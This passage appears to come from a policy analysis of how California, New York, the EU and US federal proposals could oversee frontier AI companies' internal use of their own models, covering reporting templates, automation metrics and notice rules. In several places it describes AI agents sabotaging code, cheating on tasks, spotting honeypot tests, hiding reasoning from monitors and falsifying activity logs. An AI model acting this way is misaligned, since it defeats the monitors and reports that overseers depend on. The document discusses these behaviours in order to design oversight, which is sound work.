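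Unlike SB 53, RAISE addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to identify themselves. The act's registration section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information materially changes. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company also pays a share of the regulator's costs.

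New York learns from registration which companies to question, but not which internal systems they have. The office has some room to ask for more, because the act lets it prescribe the form and requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". It is uncertain whether the office could require a list of unreleased models, since the items the act names are all administrative. The fine for a missing or false statement is also small for a company that can afford a frontier training run. According to PolicyRisk, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year. Other penalties can apply as well.

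The circular argument is perhaps less convincing for companies than for systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, and each spends hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Such companies raise money, hire well-known researchers and rent data centres, so a competent official could probably name most of them without a register. Registration solves the easier part of the problem by identifying the companies, but the official would still not know which models they were running internally or what had changed in the last month.

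### Functional and mechanical triggers

Kwon and Casper compare two ways of deciding when internal use should trigger a duty. One is a functional trigger, which depends on what the system does. A law could apply once a company relies on a system for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs it with reduced safeguards. It would apply whether the company called the work research or operations. The definition of internal deployment by "privileged tasks" that Charnock and colleagues favour is also functional. The weakness of a functional trigger is that the regulator has to rely on the company's account of what the system does.

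A mechanical trigger depends on something measurable, such as the total computation a company has used to run a model since training it (cumulative inference compute). Kwon and Casper think such a trigger would be harder to game. It would also limit how long a model could run and be exposed to theft or misuse before the company had to comply.

Suppose, for example, that a law sets the limit at 10^24 operations and a model needs 10^12 operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word). The company would reach the limit after 10^12 tokens. With 10,000 copies each producing 50 tokens a second, that would take about 23 days. A trial with 100 copies running at the same speed would take more than six years.

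The drawback is that the amount of computing does not reliably indicate the danger. In the same example, if engineers cut the computing each copy needs by a factor of ten, 10,000 copies can work for about 230 days before the duty begins, although they are no less dangerous. A single copy with permission to rewrite the training code might never reach the limit. A mechanical trigger works best as a backstop, for a company that has understated its internal use and so has not set off a functional trigger. Even then, the regulator needs some way to check the computing records, which the company also holds.

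### One company under five measures

Suppose a company with offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris spends $150 million on computing to train a general-purpose agent, using slightly more than 10^26 operations. Staff in all three offices use the agent for the company's own AI research, and the company never releases it. The table compares two versions of this company, one with a profitable older product and one that relies on investors' money.

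| Measure | Revenue above $500 million | No revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Must publish a framework that covers internal use, send summaries of internal risk assessments and report critical safety incidents | Must report critical safety incidents |
| RAISE (from January 2027) | Same duties as under SB 53, plus registration | Must report critical safety incidents |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Must take part in testing on request, if internal research counts as use in commerce; the deployment ban has no effect | Same |
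| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Would have needed a safety protocol before training | Same |
| EU AI Act | Covered on Pistillo's reading; the internal-process exemption is doubtful if the agent helps to build products | Covered on Pistillo's reading, but with a stronger claim to the exemption |

Neither version of the company would owe California or New York a public transparency report on the agent, because the company never deploys it. The version without revenue has very few duties under either state law. In New York, its one remaining duty, to report incidents, is weakly enforced because the attorney general can seek civil penalties for an unreported incident only from large developers.

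The company could also reorganize to reduce its legal obligations. If it kept the agent and all of its research out of New York, RAISE would no longer apply. If it closed the Paris office and shared no results with anyone in Europe, it would probably escape the EU AI Act even on Pistillo's reading. A company that sells nothing stays below SB 53's revenue threshold without any such planning. A threshold based on research spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would treat the two versions of the company alike if they spent the same amount.

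## Periodic reports on internal use

If the company in the last example had a profitable older product, it would have to report regularly to California and New York on the risks of its agent. These reports are due even if there has been no incident and no official suspects a problem, so they can show a regulator how the agent is ordinarily used. How well they do this depends on when they are due, what the company must include, and how much the regulator can check.

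### The Commerce Department's proposal

In 2024 the federal government came close to requiring regular reports from every frontier developer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports and surveys the defence industry, proposed amending its survey regulations to cover AI (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024).

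The proposed rule would have required a company to notify the bureau every quarter if it owned a very large computing cluster, was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to start such training within six months. The bureau would then have sent the company questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them.

These triggers did not depend on release, so the rule would have covered a model that its developer never meant to sell. The questions would have dealt with development activities, cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, which means attacking a model or its safeguards to find dangerous abilities. None of these topics is quite the same as internal use, so an official could have learned that a model was able to help with a cyberattack without learning that it was already rewriting the company's training code. The bureau might have learned this through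 its follow-up questions, but only if it had asked about internal use.

The rule never took effect. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had required the department to collect this information, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The bureau had surveyed the defence industry since long before the order, and it ran a pilot survey for the AI rule in 2024. A later administration might therefore be able to revive the idea without a new statute.

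### What California and New York receive

SB 53 and RAISE require a large frontier developer to send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York it will go to the Department of Financial Services. Summaries are due "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule".

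In California, the developer chooses the alternative schedule and tells the state in writing. The law does not define a reasonable schedule. Anthropic reports that the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a company that reported twice a year could go through a change of that size between two summaries.

The company also decides which risks to assess, how to assess them, and what to include when it summarizes the results. Delaney and colleagues point out that both laws require a company to follow the safety plan it publishes, but neither sets a minimum standard for the plan. A summary can lawfully leave out how the company ran its tests, which results contradicted its conclusions, whether its staff disagreed, and which internal uses nobody assessed.

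A summary of catastrophic risk can also leave out serious problems that fall short of a catastrophe. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an agent secretly spoiled an experiment meant to test a safeguard, that would be very worrying, but a company could reasonably conclude that it did not belong in the summary.

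These omissions matter more if the law is meant to gather evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave the public exposed. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while officials check the companies' claims. A short summary gives officials the claims but little of the evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also list recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research, among the problems California still has to address.

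### The EU's model reports

The EU's Code of Practice covers a company's use of its own models more directly. Under Measure 7.1, a company that has signed the Code must describe to the AI Office how it has used a model and expects to use it, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues.

If a company uses the same model to write its successor's training code, monitor other agents for misbehaviour, and grade the successor's safety tests, a single flaw could damage both the new model and the checks that should have caught the damage. An official who knows about this overlap can ask about it, but a general assurance that the company monitors its agents would not reveal it.

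The Code also requires the company to justify accepting the remaining risk (Measure 7.2) and describe its security measures (Measure 7.3). Its glossary defines use to include a signatory's own use of a model, and an appendix lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that companies must assess.

The main weakness is timing. If Kwon and Casper are right that the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market, the AI Office would have no chance to object during the months of internal use before then. It would still learn something useful, because the report describes that use.

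### Deciding when to report

Companies therefore have to work out for themselves what a good report would look like. Delaney and colleagues wrote the IAPS guide, published in April 2026, as a single template for California, New York and the EU. It goes beyond the legal minimum in several places. It centres on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe.

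They would have a company decide whether to report by asking three questions:

1. Does the internal system pose a higher risk than anything the company has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have gone through a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If the answer is no, the company has only its basic legal duties.
2. Has anything undermined the existing safety case? The cause could be a new ability, evidence of bad intentions, wider access or an unforeseen security incident. If so, the company sends an update within 14 days. The update covers the whole case if most of it has failed, or only the affected part. A company with no safety case yet has to write one.
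3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the company sends a quarterly report, even if it mostly repeats the previous one.

The quarterly report is there to catch small changes, such as one new tool, that would not require an update on their own.

Charnock and colleagues propose a similar schedule, with companies reporting every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. Unlike the IAPS guide, they would also require a company to report any new privileged use of a model, even if the company thinks its safety case already covers it. Otherwise, a company could move an agent from fixing bugs to generating training data without reporting the change because it had judged the risk to be the same.

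Both schemes require reports on fixed dates and when certain events trigger them, which seems right. An official can easily notice that a quarterly report is missing, but will probably never know if a company decided that a change was too small to report. Charnock and colleagues also admit that frequent triggers could lead companies to rush their reports.

Neither scheme requires a company to stop using a system while it writes the report. Under the IAPS timetable, a company could keep using a model for two weeks after its safety case failed before the regulator learned of the failure.

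### Means, motive and opportunity

The two templates organise their content differently. Delaney and colleagues start from two threats: an AI system that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals a model. For each threat, the company has to discuss means, motive and opportunity.

An AI system's means are its abilities, especially its ability to act unnoticed. Evidence about its motive comes from tests that give it a chance to misbehave when it seems to be unwatched ("honeypots"), cases in which it cheated on its tasks, and attempts to find signs of deception in its internal workings. Its opportunity depends on its permissions, the monitoring around it, and how well both hold up when testers attack them.

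An insider's means depend on how much the internal model adds to what they could do with public tools. The evidence on motive covers background checks and past security violations. Opportunity depends mainly on access, such as how many people can reach the model's weights or use a version without safety filters. Delaney and colleagues want this part of the report to go to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, because details of a company's defences would also help a spy.

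The division is useful because some of these arguments hold up longer than others. Many safety cases rely on means, the argument that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. That argument gets weaker with every new model. An argument from opportunity can last longer, as long as testers keep trying to break the controls. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies will eventually have to rely most on motive, because a very capable model with wide access would have both means and opportunity. Motive is also the hardest to measure, since some models have behaved well in tests while pursuing different aims.

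Training mistakes can weaken the evidence further. Many safety cases rely on reading a model's written reasoning, which is informative only if training has not taught the model to make that reasoning look innocent. Delaney and colleagues note at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models in a way that could have had this effect. Mythos Preview was among the models affected, and Anthropic was uncertain how much the mistake had changed the model's reasoning. A good report would mention such an incident next to any conclusion that depends on the model's reasoning.

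Under the template, a report should also give the strongest objections to its own conclusion, state what is uncertain, and explain why any listed kind of evidence is missing. If another developer's model has behaved very badly, the company should explain why it does not expect the same from its own model.

The standard of safety in the IAPS guide is more debatable. A company has to show only that an internal system adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools, not that it is safe in absolute terms. This is partly sensible, because restricting an internal model achieves little if anyone can buy an equally dangerous one. But it makes one developer's obligations depend on how careless the others are, so if every company released riskier products, every company could justify riskier internal use. Charnock and colleagues see a related danger, that a company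 will defend weak internal rules by pointing to a competitor whose rules are weaker.

The comparison also applies better to misuse than to sabotage. A public model may help a criminal as much as an internal model does, but it has no access to the company's training code.

### Capabilities, usage, mitigations and governance

Charnock and colleagues group their questions for the company under the four categories described at the start. They ask, for example, how internal models differ from public ones, how long agents work without human steering, whether staff have tried to fool the monitors, and which uses the company prohibits. A company could answer all of these without arguing that its internal use is safe.

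This makes their template less demanding than a safety case, but companies' answers are probably easier to compare. A regulator can tabulate how long each developer's agents run unsteered, while two equally persuasive safety cases may have almost nothing in common.

They recommend starting with four disclosures that would be valuable and cost companies little:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
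- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- what safety measures apply to internal models;
- what share of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what methods.

The list leaves out how long agents work unsupervised and how much computing power they receive. A regulator could learn a lot from both about how far the company has automated its research. Charnock and colleagues chose the list partly because it puts little burden or risk on companies, so it is best understood as the information developers could hardly refuse to give, and a regulator with legal powers would want more.

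### A specimen report

Suppose a company uses an unreleased coding agent to write and repair the code that trains its models. A short report on the agent, drawing on both templates, might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Subject | What the company reports | What a reader would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the report | A new version can finish work that takes an engineer two days, and the old safety case assumed it could not | Dated test results for both versions |
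| Means | The agent solves 62% of a sample of the company's own engineering tasks; the best public model solves 41% | The tasks, and how the company chose them |
| Usage | The agent usually works for six hours without steering; it made 10,000 changes to the training code in three months | System logs |
| Motive | The agent took none of 500 planted chances to misbehave; staff recorded 11 cases of cheating in ordinary work | Transcripts of the tests and of the 11 cases |
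| Opportunity | A person examined 30% of the changes; an AI monitor caught 92 of 100 acts of sabotage planted by staff | The planted examples, and access to the monitor |
| Insiders (confidential annex) | 400 staff can use the agent, 25 can use a version without refusals, and 6 can reach the weights | Access records |
| Governance | The agent may not alter the monitor or start large training runs | Permission settings |
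| Strongest objection | The agent may have recognised the planted chances as tests | Separate tests by outsiders |
| Conclusion | Continued use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of public models | Most of the above |

Readers can use these figures to estimate an upper limit on how often the agent misbehaves. If it did not misbehave in any of 500 trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). At that rate, an agent that did 20,000 jobs in the same period would have misbehaved in about 120 of them. The limit would be higher if the agent could tell the tests from real work.

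A reader can also combine the two figures on opportunity to estimate the chance that sabotage gets through. If people catch all the sabotage in the changes they examine, a harmful change gets through only when nobody examines it (70%) and the monitor misses it (8%). The chance of both is 0.70 × 0.08, or 5.6% (about 1 in 18). The true chance could be higher, because reviewers miss things and real sabotage may be harder to spot than the planted kind. An agent that attempted sabotage often would soon be caught, so the concern is a rare, well-chosen attempt.

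Under SB 53, the company could arguably reduce this table to a sentence or two saying that it had assessed the agent and found the catastrophic risk to be low, because it monitors the agent and restricts its access. That summary would contain nothing false, but the official could not calculate the 1 in 18 from it and would have no reason to ask about the 11 cases of cheating.

### Reporting how far AI research is automated

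A safety case covers the risk from a particular system. Several proposals would also have companies report how far AI systems are taking over AI research.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has the most detailed plan. The plan, set out in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), is modelled on financial regulation. Companies listed on American stock exchanges file quarterly accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and must quickly report important events in between. ARI would have frontier developers give the federal government quarterly figures on automated research, and report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

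The plan would cover companies that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It would therefore cover well-funded laboratories without customers, to which most of SB 53 does not apply.

ARI wants the filings to be based on figures that an auditor could check. The main ones are the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of that work's outputs that a person examines. Companies could add their own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' labour that AI systems replaced, but only as a supplement. Congress would set the broad categories and leave the measurement rules to the regulator.

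In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on another framework from ARI in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The framework would give the federal government a closer view of AI's role in building new models. It comes as Jay Clayton's task force is working out how the government should deal with developers.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would rely less on compulsion. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that companies and industry bodies publish information about trends in automated research, mainly on a voluntary basis. It also recommends that Congress require companies to explain how they manage the risks, and legislate on incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

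Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, participation in the testing agreements would also stay voluntary, according to the Act's sponsors. A company could therefore leave if its figures made it look bad.

ARI gives three reasons for making reporting compulsory. Automated research could speed up every other danger, and perhaps move faster than the government can set standards. Human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so good reporting will become harder to set up later. And nobody can settle whether automation will lead to runaway progress or soon stall while the evidence is held by companies that have reasons to keep it private. The last reason is the strongest, because it holds whichever prediction is right.

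### How the numbers could mislead

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, objects that metrics for recursive self-improvement do not yet exist. It is true that there is no agreed measure, but there are many candidates, each with a weakness.

| Metric | Who proposes it | How it could mislead |
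|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power used for autonomous work | ARI | It changes when an unrelated training run starts or ends |
| Share of AI outputs or code changes that a person reviews | ARI; Charnock and colleagues | Reviewers may approve work that they have barely read |
| Share of the company's own engineering tasks that a model can solve | Delaney and colleagues | It depends on how the company counts tasks, and can fall if staff set harder ones |
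| Computing power for experiments designed by AI, compared with those designed by people | Delaney and colleagues | A company can credit a person who made only small edits |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Delaney and colleagues | It includes improvements that people thought of |
| Spending on AI models for research, compared with researchers' salaries | Delaney and colleagues | Falling prices can hide growing use |
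| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Delaney and colleagues | Faster tasks do not necessarily make faster projects |
| Share of internal model use that goes to internally deployed models | Charnock and colleagues | It covers only the month before publication, so a quarterly report would miss two months |

ARI's main metric, the share of computing power used by autonomous AI agents, can rise even when the agents use no more than before. Suppose agents use 40 units in each of two quarters. In the first quarter, a large training run directed by people uses another 60 units, so the autonomous share is 40%. In the second, the run has ended and human-directed work uses only 10 units, so the share rises to 80%. A regulator would need the absolute amounts as well as the share.

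Review rates can mislead in the opposite direction. The company in the specimen report reviewed 3,000 of its agent's 10,000 changes. If each review took 20 minutes, its engineers spent 1,000 hours reviewing. If they spread those hours across all 10,000 changes, the company could report a review rate of 100%, but each change would get only six minutes. ARI partly anticipates this. It would also make companies report whether reviewers have enough time and information to assess each action, and whether they can step in before the company uses the result, though those answers are harder to audit than a percentage.

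Staff surveys and measures of a company's overall progress can give very different results. Anthropic reported that its employees estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, according to Charnock and colleagues, but the company has found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress. Both could be true. An engineer may write code four times as fast but wait just as long for a training run to finish, and some of the additional code may be for work that would not otherwise have been worth doing. A regulator who saw only the survey would think the company's progress had sped up much more than it had.

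Officials can manage most of these weaknesses by collecting several measures and keeping the definitions stable. Comparing a company's figures over time is safer than comparing them with those of a competitor that counts differently. But the measures will become less reliable if companies have more to lose from them.

This complicates another part of the Institute for Progress's plan. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that if slowing AI development ever becomes necessary, the government should specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources away from its riskiest research. They are unsure whether the policy's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, and propose only preparing for it.

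A company near such a threshold would have an obvious reason to classify an agent's work as human-directed. To encourage honesty, ARI's plan would penalize knowingly false statements but not truthful disclosures alone. But the plan also requires a company's safety framework to cover the risks of automated research and to include conditions for stopping development, so a truthful figure could still lead to a halt. The regulator would get better data if it collected these figures for several years before attaching consequences to them, but it can wait that long only if the technology does not move too fast.

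### What an outside reader can check

An official who receives only a report can check whether it answers the questions, whether its conclusion follows from the evidence, and whether it agrees with the previous report. The arithmetic on the specimen shows how useful these checks can be, but they do not establish whether any of the figures are true.

Outside experts have worked with more than the text of the reports. In May 2026, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to Charnock and colleagues, when Anthropic worked with METR on Anthropic's sabotage risk reporting, the company shared existing internal materials and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation.

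Unlike an ordinary reader, a reviewer with this kind of access can compare a published claim with the internal document behind it, ask why a test is missing, and notice when the public wording is more confident than the private wording. Materials that predate the review are especially useful because nobody wrote them to persuade the reviewer.

The reviewer still cannot confirm that the company handed over everything relevant, or that the internal documents are correct. In the specimen report, a reviewer with the test records could confirm that the monitor caught 92 of 100 planted acts of sabotage. But somebody has to attack the monitor to find out whether it would catch a kind of sabotage that the company had not imagined. When David Rein of METR did this at Anthropic, he found vulnerabilities that careful reading would not have revealed. Logs can also be unreliable, since some of the agents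 in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of what they had done.

METR's reviews also depend on a company choosing to publish a detailed report and answer questions about it. SB 53 requires only the summary, and pressure to disclose could leave companies with less to summarise. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, warn that companies may avoid examining their own governance too closely if they might have to publish unflattering findings. Confidential reports reduce this risk but don't remove it, because a company may worry more about the regulator seeing the findings than about anyone else seeing them.

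The regulator also needs people who can tell a strong report from a weak one. Delaney and colleagues accept that the value of their template depends on having such people. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, partly so that it can advise senior officials directly. State offices need the same expertise, and they recruit from a small pool. One of the writers of the Carnegie report on SB 53 has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

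## Notice to the regulator before wide internal use

A company that reports every quarter could start using a powerful new model the day after it files, and the regulator might not learn about the model for three months. A notice avoids this delay because a specific event triggers it, such as a decision to give a new agent to every engineer. The main design choices are whether the company files before or after that event, and whether the regulator can stop the event from going ahead.

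### Four designs

| Design | When the company files | What it files | What the regulator may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice after the fact | Within days or weeks of starting | A description of the system and an argument that it is safe | Ask questions while use continues |
| Prior notice alone | Before starting | The planned users, permissions and safeguards, with test results so far | Ask questions, but not delay the start |
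| Prior notice with a standstill | A fixed number of days before starting | The same plan and results | Examine them before use begins, and use any other legal power it has to intervene |
| Approval | Before starting | A full application | Refuse, or attach conditions |

Delaney and colleagues propose 14-day safety case updates, and ARI wants reports within four business days of a material change in automated research. Both are notices after the fact, so they would describe real use instead of a plan, but any early harm may already have happened.

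SB 53 and RAISE do not require prior notice of an internal rollout. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the FRONTIER Act requires a transparency report before or when a company deploys a new model, but this covers only release to outsiders. Kwon and Casper come close to proposing prior notice when they argue that internal deployment should trigger the same safety requirements as the release of a comparable system. If lawmakers applied that principle to transparency reports, companies would have to file one before internal use. But Kwon and Casper set out options without committing to a particular rule.

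A standstill adds a waiting period after notice. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court. The waiting period gives officials time to read the filing, but they need a separate power to stop the plan.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would create such a power over internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's use of its own model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, which needs only a preliminary finding, would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost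 the company up to $10 million a day.

But the Secretary would have to learn about the danger first. The bill's sources of information include incident reports and the private verifiers that the largest developers must hire. The verifiers would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. Neither source would necessarily alert the Secretary before a rollout. A standstill would complement the emergency power by giving officials time to decide whether to use it.

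None of these measures would require a company to get government approval before using its own model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's deployment ban comes closest to such a requirement, but it covers only release outside the company.

### Choosing the trigger

One possible trigger for notice is a test result. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. A law could require notice at that point, whether or not the company planned a release. This trigger is closely tied to the model's dangerous abilities, but it depends on the company running the test. Kwon and Casper also warn that companies might train their models to pass such tests.

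Staff with access are easier to count, but their number is a poor measure of how many agents are running. A single engineer can start a thousand copies of an agent, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A law that counts users should also count the agents running at the same time.

New permissions are probably the best main trigger for notice about agentic systems. An agent can do much more damage once it can change training code, start training runs, read model weights or alter the software that monitors it. Somebody normally has to grant each of these permissions, which leaves a dated record. Companies change minor permissions constantly, so the list of permissions that require notice would have to be short, or the regulator would receive too many notices.

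Use in automated AI research is harder to turn into a trigger. Staff at these companies already use AI for much of their research, so a one-time notice that a company had started would give the regulator little new information. Kwon and Casper suggest triggers based on specified types of task or integration into a new high-stakes application. A company would then have to give a new notice when an agent moved from fixing bugs to designing its successor's safety tests, even if the agent's users stayed the same.

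### What existing rules require

Article 52 of the EU AI Act is the closest rule in force to an automatic notice. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The Act presumes that a model meets the threshold once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Companies plan the computing for large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends, and so before anyone uses the model.

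The notice contains much less about internal use than a regulator would want to know. The company has to show that the model meets the threshold, and it may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. It does not have to say which employees will use the model or what the model may change. A company that never intends to release the model could raise the doubts Pistillo discusses about whether the Act applies.

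SB 53 and RAISE require a review of safeguards before extensive internal use, which is closer to the right time for notice, but the company does not have to notify anyone. Delaney and colleagues mention in a footnote that Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing Mythos Preview before using it internally, and that the review included checks for deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability tests. A company could do a review like this, decide to go ahead, and not tell the state until a later quarterly summary, if the summary mentions it.

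The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not provide for notice to the government either. In December, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These milestones concern how the companies supervise themselves.

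### The White House's unpublished framework

The federal government has a voluntary arrangement for seeing models early. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, with the help of classified tests of their hacking ability.

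The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days for this period, while some industry officials wanted 14 days.

The 30 days count back from release, not from first internal use. A company could use a model internally for a year before submitting it, and if it never planned to release the model, the 30-day period would have no date to count from. Officials seem to have pushed the review even later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, at a White House meeting on 4 August, officials encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible.

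Axios also reported that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*) that this suggests a company's own staff might lose some access to the model during the review. If so, the framework includes a partial standstill on internal use.

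Axios does not specify whose employees it means, though, and they could be government staff handling the submitted copy. Even on Nolan's reading, the restriction would apply only if the company had volunteered, and it would begin after the company had perhaps used the model for weeks.

Nobody outside the process can settle the question, because the White House chose not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, who compared the situation with banking, where outside auditors need to understand what counts as a violation.

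Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations wrote to the president on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. They accepted that parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that month that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results or say who had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive".

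There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because a developer could train its model to do well on published ones. But that is no reason to withhold how long a review lasts, who conducts it or whether staff must stop using the model, since publishing those rules would reveal nothing about the tests.

### When a regulator would have heard about Mythos Preview

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. Because both dates are public, the model is a useful test of these designs. The table shows when each rule would have required Anthropic to tell a regulator, regardless of anything it may have told officials informally.

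| Rule | Assumption | Latest date of notice | Compared with the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days' prior notice | Anthropic knew the date of first use a month ahead | 25 January | 72 days before |
| White House framework, had it existed | Anthropic volunteered the model 30 days before announcing it | 8 March | 30 days before |
| Notice within 14 days after first use | The period began on 24 February | 10 March | 28 days before |
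| Quarterly report, favourable timing | Anthropic reported on 31 March and mentioned the model | 31 March | 7 days before |
| Quarterly report, unfavourable timing | Anthropic had last reported on 23 February | 23 May | 46 days after |

With quarterly reports, how soon the regulator learns about a model depends heavily on when in the quarter the company starts using it. If a company reports every 91 days and is equally likely to start using a model on any day in between, the average wait is about 45 days. The regulator would have a 46% chance (42 ÷ 91) of hearing about a model like Mythos Preview within 42 days, and only if the report mentioned it.

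According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic decided against general release because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Four weeks' warning might have helped a government start preparing its own systems. Notice within 14 days would have been enough for this and would not have delayed Anthropic.

Prior notice would have given the government about six more weeks, but the filing would have contained less evidence. A filing on 25 January could not have included the results of a review Anthropic carried out just before internal use began. If Anthropic had waited for those results and filed on 24 February, a 30-day standstill would have postponed internal use to 26 March, 12 days before the announcement.

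A compromise is to apply the standstill only to wide use. Anthropic could have notified the regulator on 24 February, begun a small trial the same day, and expanded it from 26 March if officials had not intervened. The regulator would have learned of the model 42 days before the public did, and could have seen results from the trial before deciding whether to act. The standstill would not protect anyone from harm during the trial, so the model's permissions would have to be narrow until it ended.

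### What a notice would have revealed about OpenAI's paused model

An early notice is less helpful if the company does not yet know what is wrong with its model. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited use, the model had failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

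OpenAI used the failures to write new tests and worked further to make the model less likely to take unwanted actions. It also gave users more visibility and control, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. In *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, Tarre (2026) notes that the model had earlier done mathematical work inside the company. OpenAI said this work led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry.

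A prior notice would presumably have included the results of the original tests, which showed no sign of these failures. Officials could have spent a 30-day standstill studying those results and still approved of the plan. They would have needed to test the model on long tasks themselves to have much chance of finding the problem.

The notice would still have shown that OpenAI was about to use a model that could work for long periods, and which safeguards it had. OpenAI later concluded that monitors had to consider what outcome a series of actions was working toward, as well as whether each action was allowed. An expert official might have raised that point on reading the plan, but it would be unwise to count on this, since OpenAI's own specialists had not foreseen the failures.

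A notice to the regulator would have been most informative after the pause, when OpenAI knew what had gone wrong. The 14-day updates in the IAPS guide would cover this. Another notice before OpenAI restored access would have let officials compare the old safeguards with the new ones. A law that required only one filing, before first use, would have produced neither notice.

OpenAI sees the episode as support for "iterative deployment", which means using a model in stages and learning from each one. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the facts support it fairly well, since the failures appeared only in use. This is a good argument against requiring official permission before a company tries a model at all. It also supports a check between limited and wide use, when the limited use has produced new evidence to examine.

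### Does internal rollout have a starting point?

All these designs assume that a company can tell when a rollout begins. Kwon and Casper doubt that deployment always has a single start date, because staff may move gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it, and one model can split into several variants for different jobs.

The case of Mythos Preview partly supports this. Anthropic wrote in the *Claude Mythos Preview system card* that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less frequent human interaction than it gave earlier models. This change happened over time, so a notice about the plans for 24 February might not have mentioned it.

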